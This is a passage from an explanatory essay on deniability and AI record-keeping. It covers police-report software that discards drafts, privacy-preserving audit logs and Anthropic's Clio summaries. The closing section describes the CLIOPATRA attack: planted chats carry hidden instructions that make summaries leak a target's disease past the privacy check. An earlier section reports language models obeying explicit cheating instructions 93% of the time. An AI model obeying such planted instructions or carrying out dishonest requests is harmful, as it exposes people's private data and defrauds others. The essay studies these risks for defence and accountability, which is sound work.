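Statistics makes the evidence ratio explicit. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a way to ask people about things they might not want to admit, such as taking drugs or cheating on their taxes. Each respondent privately used a spinner to choose which of two opposite statements to answer. A later version with coins is easier to follow.

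Suppose a survey asks people whether they have taken bribes at work. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

Someone who has taken a bribe says "yes" with a probability of ½ + ¼ = ¾. Someone who hasn't says "yes" only when the second coin requires it, which happens with a probability of ¼. A "yes" is therefore ¾ ÷ ¼ = 3 times as likely from someone who has taken a bribe as from someone who hasn't.

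If we thought there was a 10% chance that a particular person had taken bribes, a "yes" would raise it only to 25%. Imagine 1,000 such people, of whom 100 have taken bribes. About 75 of those 100 will say "yes", along with about 225 of the 900 honest people. Only about 75 of these 300 people are guilty, so each of them can plausibly say that the coin determined their answer.

Researchers can still estimate how common bribery is. If a share p of people have taken bribes, the expected share of "yes" answers is ¼ + p/2, so a result of 30% gives an estimate of p = 10%. The protection makes this estimate less precise. When the true figure is 10%, researchers need about nine times as many respondents for the same precision as they would with a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

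The protection also weakens with repetition. If someone answers the same question three times, with new coin flips each time, and says "yes" every time, the ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and a 10% suspicion rises to 75%. Differential privacy, a modern standard for publishing statistics about people, generalises the idea by limiting how much any one person's data can change the probability of any published result.

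Randomised response is unusual because its designers choose the ratio in advance and can tell people what it is, whereas an official who speaks in euphemisms does not know how strong a later denial will be.

### The case for deniability

Deniability can help hold powerful people to account by protecting those who report them. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel study a boss who threatens to punish any employee who reports wrongdoing. If an inspector comes only after a report, the boss knows from the visit that somebody talked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore argue that the inspector should not respond to reports too predictably, and should sometimes investigate without a report.

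For example, suppose only one employee knows about the wrongdoing, and the inspector visits after 60% of reports and in 20% of periods without a report. A visit then has an evidence ratio of three, the same as a "yes" in the coin survey. If the boss thought there was a 10% chance that the employee would report, seeing the inspector raises the probability that the employee did to only 25%. The drawback is that the inspector wastes some visits on honest firms.

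Chassang later tested a related method with Laura Boudreau and other economists in a phone survey of garment workers in Bangladesh. For some workers, the survey recorded a random share of answers about harassment as complaints, regardless of what the workers said, so a manager who saw a complaint could not be sure that the worker had made it. After the researchers allowed for the artificial complaints, reported rates of sexual and physical harassment nearly quadrupled from below 2%. This is strong evidence that fear had kept workers quiet, and that deniability gave the company information it had not obtained by asking directly.

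The method is much better for finding a problem than for punishing one person. A company can't fairly dismiss a manager over a single complaint, because the software may have created it. A victim who wants the manager held accountable still has to give up deniability.

A second argument is that people deliberate better when they can speak tentatively. Members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee asked fewer questions once they knew that outsiders would read their words. But this mainly supports confidentiality or delayed publication. CIA officials had deniability as well as secrecy, and the deniability made them less frank, because a superior can't later deny knowing about a plan that a subordinate has described plainly. The Church Committee wanted them to use "brutally frank language" instead.

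The argument is stronger for people under hostile governments. A forum is supposed to hold the powerful to account, but a government that jails people for being gay or for organising a protest uses evidence against people with little power. People there have no duty to help it build a case.

It is less certain how much deniability helps them. It is most useful against a government whose courts still require evidence. A ratio of only three won't protect someone from secret police who make arrests on a 25% suspicion. In such a country it is safer to avoid suspicion altogether, and a deniable app that few people use may attract it.

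### The case against it

Deniability tends to shift blame onto subordinates, because the people who carry out an order usually leave more evidence than the person who gave it. Suppose a manager at the marketplace wants employees to approve refund requests without reading them, but says only "keep the queue moving". A manager who wanted careful work done quickly might say the same. When a seller complains, the log will contain employee-17's hasty approvals but nothing that shows what the manager meant.

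Subordinates can take advantage of the same ambiguity. The Church Committee couldn't tell whether presidents had secretly authorised the plots or the CIA had acted without authority. If the presidents were innocent, the system meant to protect them made it impossible to clear them. The committee also found that officials are more likely to act recklessly when they expect their decisions to stay hidden.

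Deniability is worst for people who need redress, since they usually have to prove their case. The Finnish nurse with HIV lost in the national courts because she couldn't prove that anyone had looked at her file, and anyone who had could safely deny it. An evidence ratio of one favours whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof.

Many users of messaging apps seem to agree. Yadav, Gosain and Seamons (2023) surveyed 664 Americans and found that deniability was not socially accepted, and that most preferred messages that senders couldn't disown. Someone who receives threats, for example, will want to prove who sent them.

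The Swiss cases weaken both sides of this argument. If courts ignore cryptographic deniability, it rarely stops a victim from proving a threat and rarely protects a dissident. Deniability matters much more when no usable evidence exists, as with a spoken order or a file that anyone could open without leaving a trace.

### Private people and people with power

*Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?* describes deniable protocols as letting "politicians and dissidents alike" disown their messages. Most people would like to protect only the dissidents. One obvious rule is to allow deniability for private individuals but not for people who exercise power over others.

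The line fits the clearest cases. A president who orders a killing should have to answer for it, while a voter owes nobody an account of their vote. It also follows from the purpose of accountability, which is to let people question those whose decisions affect them. But many people have power over some people and very little over others.

A junior official who decides claims for disability benefits has power over claimants, and a rejected claimant should be able to find out who decided and on what grounds. But the official has little power compared with a minister who quietly tells staff to reject more claims. A written record of that instruction would protect the official, who might otherwise be blamed for following it. If the official then reports the minister to an inspector, deniability is justified for the report, although it is not justified for the decisions on claims.

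Medical notes are a harder case. Doctors have great power over their patients, and a patient injured by their doctor needs the notes to prove it. But in a country that prosecutes abortion, the same notes could be used to convict both doctor and patient. The shared key from off-the-record messaging wouldn't help, because the patient could use it to check that the notes were genuine but not to prove it to a court. If the same state hears injury claims and prosecutes abortions, it is hard to preserve evidence for one purpose without preserving it for the other. In that case, the patient should arguably decide whether the details go on record, since the patient has the most to lose either way.

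Journalists have power too, because a false story can ruin somebody. The talk description in Papers We Love's *New York* (2017) gives the example of a reporter who meets a source off the record. Both can later deny what was said, and the reporter has to confirm the information elsewhere before using it. This arrangement is sensible because the reporter answers publicly for the story, with evidence that doesn't depend on the source, and the source stays protected. It works less well if the source is a minister spreading lies about a rival, because the minister is using a whistleblower's protection to exercise power in secret.

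Private individuals can also have power over each other. A man who threatens his former girlfriend holds no office, but he shouldn't be able to deny sending her the messages.

These cases suggest that protection for deniability should depend more on the act than on the person. Someone who makes a decision that binds or harms another person should leave evidence that a fair forum can use. Asking a question, voting, confiding in someone or reporting a superior usually deserves more protection. This version still depends on a fair forum, so it can't fully settle the doctor's case.

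Software can't easily apply this distinction. An app that deletes its messages gives the same deniability to a clerk who asks a friend whether an order is legal and to the manager who gave the order. Employers and governments therefore have to make rules for people as well as choose the right software. For example, an official might be free to use the app with friends but have to send instructions to staff through a channel that saves messages.

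## AI systems that leave no record

An unlogged system creates no lasting record of its use, or deletes the record before anyone else can ask for it. Whether this is fair depends largely on who needs the record. A woman who asks a chatbot how to leave a violent husband is safer if nobody can read the conversation afterwards. But if software for writing police reports discards its drafts, officers have less to explain, and a defendant may lose the only evidence of where a false sentence came from.

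### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, launched Draft One in 2024 to cut the time officers spend on paperwork. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how the software now works:

1. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether anyone was arrested.
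3. The officer can add details by speaking or typing. If the department allows it, an officer can even skip the recordings and rely on these details alone.
4. A language model writes a narrative, with bracketed gaps where the transcript lacks information.
5. The officer edits the draft, types their name under a statement that it is accurate, and submits it or copies it into the department's own records system.

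The model works from what people said and does not process the video. Someone who says "yeah" to show they are listening might therefore appear to have agreed with the officer, or even confessed.

Departments can turn on settings that make officers read the draft. One inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", which the officer must delete before submitting the report. Another requires the officer to change 10% to 40% of the words, although moving words around counts as a change. By default, the software does not draft reports about felonies or incidents that led to an arrest, but departments can lift both restrictions.

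### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation found

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on Axon's manuals and public records from dozens of police agencies. It found that the software saved neither the original draft nor the officer's edits. The draft disappeared once the officer copied the text and closed the browser window. If an officer generated several drafts, nobody could later check whether the model had interpreted the same audio differently each time.

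Draft One kept an audit log, but EFF found that it recorded only three kinds of action: requesting a draft, signing the statement of accuracy and changing the settings. An auditor could see from the log that an officer had used Draft One on a certain day, but not what the software had written.

Even counting the AI-written reports was difficult. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list theirs. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the words "Draft One", which appeared in a disclosure it required officers to include. In Colorado, the Frederick police asked Axon for help with a journalist's request, and an administrator there wrote to the company, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them." Axon, it turned out, had already been tracking these reports internally.

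EFF argues that the missing AI drafts give police officers plausible deniability. If an officer's report states that a suspect reached for his waistband, and the officer tells the court something different, the officer can say that the AI wrote the sentence and that they missed it when editing. Without the draft, it is hard to prove whether the officer lied or was careless, and carelessness is a much less serious offence.

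This deniability has limits. The department normally still has the recording, so a defence lawyer can compare the report with it. The officer also signed the report, and so is responsible for any false sentence in it, whoever wrote it. The software's draft matters most when the officer's honesty is in dispute. It can also help an honest officer, who may otherwise be unable to prove that the software invented a false sentence.

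### Axon's reply

At a round table for police customers, an Axon product manager said that the company discards drafts "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". He said Axon stored only the report an officer submitted to Axon's own records system, and nothing if the officer pasted the text into another company's system. A colleague added that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. Axon also points to the audit log as evidence that departments can monitor the software's use.

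The comparison with a word processor is reasonable for the officer's own edits, since few people would want their employer to keep every sentence they typed and deleted. But EFF replies that a Draft One report has two sources, and that the first draft is needed to tell the software's contribution from the officer's. Keeping that draft would not expose anything the officer typed and deleted.

Comparing drafts with final reports can also help show how often the software makes mistakes. Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) describes how the company can do this itself after a language model removes personal details. Defendants have at least as good a reason to want that comparison.

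### The laws in California and Utah

California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Penal Code section 13663*, a police report written partly or fully with AI must disclose that use and name the program, and the officer must sign the report to verify its facts. The agency must keep the first draft and an audit log for as long as it keeps the report. The log must identify the person who used the AI and any footage used.

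The original bill went further and would have required agencies to keep all drafts created before the final report. KQED's *New State Law Requires Additional Safeguards When Police Use Generative AI* reports that police groups opposed it, and that the president of one, the Police Officers Research Association of California, welcomed amendments that "significantly narrowed" it. Under the final law, an AI draft also does not count as an officer's statement. This is fair to officers, because a lawyer could otherwise present the software's mistakes as the officer's own words.

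The law doesn't give the public access to the drafts, and it sets no penalty for an agency that fails to keep them. California exempts police narratives from its public records law, and defendants will mostly have to obtain drafts through the courts.

Utah's law, in force since 7 May 2025, is weaker. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to have a policy on generative AI, reports to carry a disclaimer, and authors to certify that they have checked the reports for accuracy. It doesn't require anyone to keep a draft, so a Utah officer could still blame the AI for a false sentence. A second bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made agencies publish which safeguards they use and whether staff can turn them off. The state senate passed it with no votes against, but it died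 in the House on 6 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

### What Axon has changed

Axon announced that from December 2025 police departments in the US, but not elsewhere, could choose to keep original drafts. The setting is off by default, so a department in another state can keep discarding drafts. Administrators can also now produce a department-wide report on Draft One use, a feature EFF could not find in 2025.

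Even with the option turned on, Axon saves only the AI's original version. It doesn't save the officer's later edits, or what the officer said or typed in step 3, though the log shows whether the officer added anything there. If the report contains a false sentence, the draft might therefore help as follows:

| Is the sentence in the saved draft? | Did the officer add details beforehand? | Likely source |
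|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | The officer, while editing |
| Yes | No | The AI or an error in the transcript, which the officer failed to correct |
| Yes | Yes | Either the AI or the officer |

An officer can still lie deniably by dictating the lie in step 3. The model will put it into good prose, and the saved draft will make the lie look like the software's work. California's law doesn't clearly prevent this, because it requires agencies to keep the AI's output and a list of the footage, but not everything the officer told the AI. Saving the officer's added details with the draft would fix this.

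Another setting deletes drafts along with the footage. In California, using it would break the law if a department keeps reports longer than footage, as many might. Axon warns departments in that position not to turn it on.

### Services that keep nothing for the user's sake

Other systems discard records to protect the person who uses them. They differ greatly in how much they discard.

ChatGPT's Temporary Chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days. They are hidden from a spouse who shares the computer, but until they are deleted, OpenAI can access them and a court can order OpenAI to hand them over.

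Business customers can negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the provider discards each request after processing it. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer them for some of their services, but make exceptions for what they judge to be misuse. OpenAI may keep an uploaded image for human review if its software flags it as possible child sexual abuse material. As of early 2026, Anthropic could keep requests and answers for up to two years if it had flagged them as breaking its rules.

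Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, tries to make such a promise checkable. An iPhone uses it for AI tasks that are too demanding for the phone itself:

1. Apple publishes a hash of every version of the server software in a tamper-evident public log, and lets outside researchers inspect the software.
2. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server is running a version in that log.
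3. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed the check can read it.
4. The server answers and deletes the request. Its software has no general-purpose logging and no way for Apple's engineers to log in and look around.

Apple thus keeps a careful record of the software but not of the conversations. If a user received dangerous advice from a server, investigators could find out which software the server was running, but they would have to get a copy of the advice from the user.

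Encrypted assistants, such as Proton's Lumo, save conversations in a form that only the user can unlock. Lumo's servers have to read a message to answer it, but Proton promises not to log it and encrypts the saved history with the user's key. Confer, from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, goes further by running the model in a sealed part of the server's hardware designed to prevent the operator from accessing it.

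Finally, people can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own computer without an internet connection. No provider can then see the conversation, refuse a request or ban the user. There may still be a record, since popular programs for running such models save chats or prompts on the user's disk.

| System | Who could still reconstruct a conversation |
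|---|---|
| Temporary Chat | OpenAI for about 30 days; afterwards only someone who saved a copy |
| Zero-retention contract | The business, if it keeps its own log; the provider only for flagged requests |
| Private Cloud Compute | The user, from their phone |
| Encrypted assistant | The user, or anyone who gets their password or unlocked device |
| Open-weight model at home | The user, or anyone who searches the computer, if the program saved the chat |

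Under a zero-retention contract, the business that uses the AI often holds the only evidence. If the marketplace had such a contract for its refund agent, it could still log the €480 refund in full. But if it deleted that log, the seller couldn't get another copy from the model's provider.

A court could also order an AI provider that has kept no records to start logging one user. In 2021 Swiss authorities ordered the email service Proton to record a French climate activist's internet address, which it didn't normally do. Apple's design makes such an order harder to carry out, because software altered to do this would have to appear in a public log before phones would use it.

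Even when an AI system keeps no logs, its actions usually leave traces elsewhere. An agent on a home computer can't transfer money without creating a record at a bank. But if someone uses the same computer to write a threatening letter and posts it by hand, there may be no digital trace outside the machine.

### Letting the AI do the cheating

Even a complete log can leave the user with plausible deniability if the user never told the AI exactly what to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how people use this freedom to be vague in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

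In the main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine do it and instructed it in one of three ways. They wrote explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", chose example data with varying amounts of cheating for it to learn from, or set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

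| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose the training data | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | 12–16% |

More people cheated when they could describe the lie less precisely. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can hardly avoid knowing that it is dishonest, whereas turning a dial towards profit feels more like an ordinary business decision.

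In other studies in the series, participants wrote instructions in plain language, and researchers gave them to human helpers and language models. When told to cheat outright in the die-roll task, the humans complied 42% of the time and the models 93%. A human helper who refuses can also testify about the request later, but if an AI agent carries it out and nobody keeps a log, there may be no witness.

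Only small sums were at stake and nobody could lose their job, so the exact percentages wouldn't carry over to an office. But the researchers recorded every participant's choices, and people still cheated far more with the dial than with the rules. Recording instructions is therefore unlikely to stop this kind of dishonesty on its own.

A log of vague instructions isn't very good evidence either, as the CIA director's cable about Lumumba showed. If a manager tells the refund agent to "minimise losses" and it starts rejecting valid complaints, investigators would learn more from a log that also included the other settings the manager could have chosen and the results the manager later saw. A manager who saw that the agent had rejected 90% of complaints and left the instruction unchanged would find it harder to plead ignorance.

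The company can also require explicit instructions for sensitive decisions, such as a written rule on which complaints to reject. This would make the log more useful and, if the experiments' results hold in practice, make people more honest.

### Destroying a record and never creating one

The law treats someone who destroys evidence much more harshly than someone who never had any. US rules on spoliation apply to records that a party should have preserved, and don't generally require anyone to create a record for a future opponent.

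In 2008, while facing several legal and regulatory matters, Google turned off the history of staff chats by default. Chats with the history off disappeared after 24 hours. After Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store in August 2020, Google left its employees to decide which chats to save, and many saved none.

In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had meant to keep its deleted chats out of Epic's case against it. He later told the jury it could infer that the chats would have been unfavourable to Google, and the jury found for Epic. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in a separate case about its search engine. He declined to punish the company for its deleted chats because a penalty wouldn't have changed the outcome, but he warned that a company that leaves it to its employees to preserve evidence does so "at its own peril".

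Google's legal mistake was to keep written records for only 24 hours when it had a duty to preserve them. If its managers had discussed the same matters in unrecorded phone calls, Epic would have had no lost evidence to complain about. A company that wants to avoid the same trouble with AI might conclude that it should choose a tool that never stores anything.

In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, including Temporary Chats. OpenAI told customers with zero-retention contracts that the order didn't affect them, because there was nothing to preserve. Users who had relied on deleting their chats therefore lost privacy that these customers kept.

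The line between keeping a record and keeping none isn't always clear, because every computer stores data for at least a moment. In 2006 film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. The site had turned off its server logs, but in 2007 a federal court in California ruled that data passing through the server's temporary memory counted as stored information. The court ordered TorrentSpy to start saving that data, but didn't punish the site for not saving it earlier. TorrentSpy responded by blocking visitors from the US.

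A lawyer could make a similar argument about Draft One, since each draft existed in an officer's browser for long enough to save. The police also write many reports with a possible prosecution in mind, so they can hardly deny that the need for the evidence was foreseeable. But the US Supreme Court ruled in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) that losing potentially useful evidence violates a defendant's constitutional rights only if the police acted in bad faith. An officer who used the software as designed and closed the browser tab could probably show good faith. Axon's remark about "disclosure headaches" is more damaging, but Axon is a vendor and the court's test applies to the police.

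Courts can therefore do little about a record that nobody created. A legislature can require the record in advance, as California has done for first drafts and the EU AI Act will do for high-risk systems. A missing record is then a violation in itself, and nobody has to prove why it is missing.

### Do logging duties push people to unlogged tools?

Critics of logging duties argue that people will respond by using tools that keep no log. Finance provides good evidence that this can happen. US rules have long required brokers to keep their business messages, yet bankers routinely discussed business over WhatsApp and private text messages. In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined 16 Wall Street firms more than $1.1 billion for failing to keep these messages. The people breaking the rules included supervisors responsible for enforcing them.

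However, the logging duty was probably not the only reason bankers used WhatsApp. Clients liked it, and a banker may have used it because it was convenient. Similarly, people use private AI accounts at work because these are better or easier to get than the official tool, so a company that removed its logs wouldn't necessarily get them to return to it.

The effect of displacement also depends on which requests move. Suppose a company's staff send 1,000 sensitive requests a month to its AI assistant, 50 of which involve misconduct. The company's log records 80% of requests, and so 40 of the 50. The company then installs a log that records 99%, and 100 requests a month move to private accounts. If staff move requests regardless of whether they involve misconduct, only about five of the 50 move, and the new log records about 45. But if 40 of the 50 move, the new log records only about 10. The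 company would then have 891 entries a month instead of 800, but a record of far less of the misconduct.

The calculation supports strict logging where people can't easily switch to an unlogged AI system. An employee can ask a chatbot on their own phone for advice, but can't use it to pay a refund from the company's account. A log at the payment service will record the refund whichever AI system requested it. The risk of people switching is a much stronger objection to logging questions, drafts and advice, which are also the uses where people have the best reasons to want privacy.

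Police reports are a difficult case because an officer can write one almost anywhere. California's definition covers AI that drafts narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The law may therefore not cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot and pastes the answer into a report, and the department may have no record that the officer used AI.

In November 2025, in a case about immigration agents' use of force in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis described footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from a short description and some images. She thought the use of ChatGPT might explain why the agents' reports were inaccurate. The public learned of it only because the agent's body camera was running.

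Banning AI-written reports doesn't solve the problem either. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses to accept them, but an officer who secretly uses a chatbot may leave no log for the office to check. A police department would do better to extend the record-keeping duty to every AI tool used for a report and make concealment a disciplinary offence. Some officers would still break the rule, but they could no longer say that the software hadn't kept the draft.

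## Ways to keep evidence while exposing less

To expose less without discarding the whole log, an organisation can delete the sensitive part early, lock it so that no single person can open it, or let an outsider check whether a rule was followed without reading the entries. Each design loses some evidence or adds a new way to fail.

A benefits office is a good test case because it has great power over people and holds a lot of information about them. Suppose an office in the EU uses an AI system to check 10,000 claims a month against wage and address records. In about 200 cases, the system proposes stopping or reducing a payment, and an employee approves the change. For each check, the log holds event data, such as the time, model version, result and approving employee. It also holds a content file with the records the model received and the text it produced.

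### Keeping content for less time than event data

The simplest design is to delete content sooner than event data. The office could keep event data for two years and content for 30 days. After a month, nobody could steal a claimant's bank statements from the log, but an investigator could still find out which model version handled the claim and who approved the result. Event data is often enough for an investigation. In the mortgage case from Ojewale and colleagues, most of what the bank's reviewers needed concerned versions, settings and approvals, which contain nothing the customer wrote.

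People who complain late have less evidence. A claimant who complains in the second month can prove that her payment stopped, but not which record caused the model's error. The remaining event data can also reveal private information, as the EU's Court of Justice recognised in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

The office can recover much of the lost evidence with an automatic version of the litigation hold. A hold that starts with a complaint comes too late for anyone who complains after day 30, so it should start with the harmful decision. The office could keep the content files for every stopped or reduced payment for a year, which gives people that long to challenge the decision, and delete the rest after a month. At any time it would then have about 12,200 content files (9,800 from the past month's routine checks and 2,400 from a year of stopped or reduced payments), about 90% fewer than the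 120,000 it would have if it kept everything for a year.

The office would lose evidence of mistakes that look routine, though. If a claimant's rent rose and the system wrongly left her payment unchanged, the log would label the result "no change" and the content would be deleted after 30 days. Holds are harder to design for a chatbot, which has no equivalent of a stopped payment. Its provider would have to rely on software that detects harmful conversations or on users who report them, and both will miss some cases.

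### Codes instead of names

The office can also replace each claimant's name in the log with a code, called a pseudonym, and have another organisation hold the table that links codes to names. An engineer looking for a fault would see that claimant K7Q2 lost a payment, but not who K7Q2 is. If the claimant complains, the organisation with the table can find the right entries.

If a log replaces each person's name with a permanent code, an investigator can see that the system stopped the same person's payment three times. But a long history is also easier to recognise. Someone who knows that a neighbour had twins in May and lost her job in August might find her in the log without the table that links codes to names. Changing the codes every month makes this harder, but the investigator then needs the table to follow one claim over time.

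Pseudonyms do little for free text, which can identify its writer without a name, so the content files need a different kind of protection.

### Destroying the key instead of the log

Erasure seems to conflict with the hash chain that protects a log from tampering, because deleting an entry breaks the chain. The office can avoid this by keeping the content outside the chain:

1. For each content file, the software generates a random encryption key and a salt, which is a long random number.
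2. It encrypts the file with the key and stores it separately from the log.
3. It hashes the original file together with the salt and writes only the hash into the log entry.
4. To check the file later, an investigator decrypts it, hashes it with the salt and compares the result with the entry.
5. To erase the file, the office destroys the key and the salt. The hash stays in the log, so the chain still passes every check.

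The salt prevents guessing. Suppose the file held only a nine-digit identity number. A modern graphics card can hash all billion possible numbers in about a second, so without a salt, anyone with the log could find out which number matched.

Destroying a short key is much easier than finding every copy of a file, including those in old backups, but it works only if nobody has copied the key or the readable file. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, notes in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that encrypted data stay unintelligible only until someone breaks the encryption. The office should therefore also delete every copy of the encrypted file it can reach.

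This design also makes it easy to destroy evidence. A manager who regrets a decision could destroy one key and blame a routine erasure request, though the log would still show that the file had existed. The office can make this harder by recording why each key was destroyed and by requiring a second organisation's consent to destroy the key to a file under a hold.

### Is the leftover hash or pseudonym personal data?

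A salted hash is personal data for as long as the office can link it to a person. The EDPB treats both encrypted data and salted hashes as personal data, so the GDPR still applies to them. Once the office has destroyed the file and the salt, the hash should no longer be linkable to anyone if the salt was good and never leaked, and would then probably be anonymous. But the log entry around it also contains a time, an amount and a code, which may still identify the claimant. The EDPB acknowledges that full anonymisation is difficult in practice, and recommends other tools to organisations that don't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes.

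Parts of these guidelines don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, like the office's log, though the EDPB suggests that the same safeguards could help there. A single operator can also take an easier approach, deleting all entries older than two years and keeping only the last of their hashes as the starting value for the rest of the chain.

Pseudonymised data can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB hadn't told them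 about Deloitte.

The CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, because a recipient may be unable to identify anyone. But the duty of the Single Resolution Board (SRB) to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments. Because it could, it had to tell them about Deloitte, the recipient, even if Deloitte could not identify them.

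The coded log is therefore still personal data for the office. A copy may be anonymous data for a university that receives it for independent research and has no realistic way to identify the claimants. The office must still tell claimants that it shares the log.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which apply the ruling, keep this exception narrow. A company that stores the log on the office's behalf holds personal data even if it can't identify anyone, because the office can. The university's copy counts as personal data if the university could easily hire someone to identify the claimants. A contract that forbids this helps, but less than a legal ban would.

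The law is still unsettled. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation were open for comments until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The European Commission wrote its reading of the ruling into a proposed law, but the Council, which represents the member states, rejected that reading in February 2026 (Stalla-Bourdillon, *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, 2026). For now, an organisation that shares a coded log would be wise to protect it as personal data.

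### Keys that no one person holds

The office can read its own encrypted files because it has the keys. To prevent this, it can split a key among five parties so that opening a file requires any three of them to cooperate. The five might be the office's complaints unit, its data protection officer, the ombudsman, a claimants' association and a court.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that many parabolas pass through two given points, but only one passes through three. Suppose the key is the number 7:

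1. The software picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, which give the curve f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x².
2. It gives each party one point on the curve: f(1) = 12, f(2) = 23, f(3) = 40, f(4) = 63 and f(5) = 92.
3. It deletes the key and the curve.
4. Any three parties can recover the key, which is f(0). The first three calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7.

Two parties can fit a curve to their points for any value of f(0), so they learn nothing about the key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, because ordinary arithmetic would reveal some information about the key.

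If each of the five parties has a 10% chance of losing its share, the chance that three or more lose theirs, making the files unrecoverable, is only about 0.9%. Likewise, if each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more are corrupt is about 0.9%. Both figures assume that the parties are independent, so five officials who answer to the same minister would offer much less protection.

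When three parties combine their shares of a key on one computer, whoever runs that computer could keep a copy of the key. If that key protected all 12,200 files, a single complaint could expose all of them. To avoid this, the office can split a separate key for each file, or use threshold decryption, in which each party does part of the calculation for one file and nobody ever assembles the main key.

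Agreement takes time, which matters to a claimant who can't pay her rent. Once a file is open, its readers can also copy it. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues call this the copy problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. They also describe a "recursive oversight problem", in which an overseer who can see sensitive information could misuse it and so needs an overseer too.

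Recording each access to the log helps with this. Before releasing a key, the system that holds the keys can write an entry listing the reader, the file, the reason and the parties who agreed, and send a copy to the ombudsman. The entry won't show what the reader copied, and no entry is made when someone reaches the decrypted files another way, such as an engineer with access to the computer that decrypts them.

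Someone also has to react to improper access, as the hospital trial showed. The claimant may be the best person to notice it. If the office notified her whenever someone opened her file, she might notice that it was opened in a month when nothing was happening with her claim.

### Summaries instead of reading chats

Split keys suit a single complaint. An overseer who wants to find a pattern nobody has complained about would have to open thousands of files. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic looks for such patterns without staff reading the conversations:

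1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Other software groups similar summaries together.
3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes groups that still contain private information.

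In one example, running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines. A reviewer reading any single conversation might miss this kind of coordination. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio offers no formal guarantee of privacy.

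How much private information leaks depends heavily on how the system writes its descriptions. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Dropping groups with fewer than 25 conversations and filtering the text reduced the leaks to zero, but also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the filter included patterns for the planted strings. Clio also tells its models to leave out private details, so it should leak much less than a system that quotes.

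An attacker who can add conversations is a greater threat. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats as targets. The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's so that Clio groups them together. Instructions hidden in the planted chats then make the summary reveal the target's disease. With Claude models and 1,000 other chats, an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom named the right disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing from those facts alone.

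A more cautious version of the attack named a disease only when a summary revealed it. With the Claude models, the diseases it named were always correct, but it succeeded less often as the number of other chats grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, it worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Across four families of models, Clio's check for private information flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted a disease.

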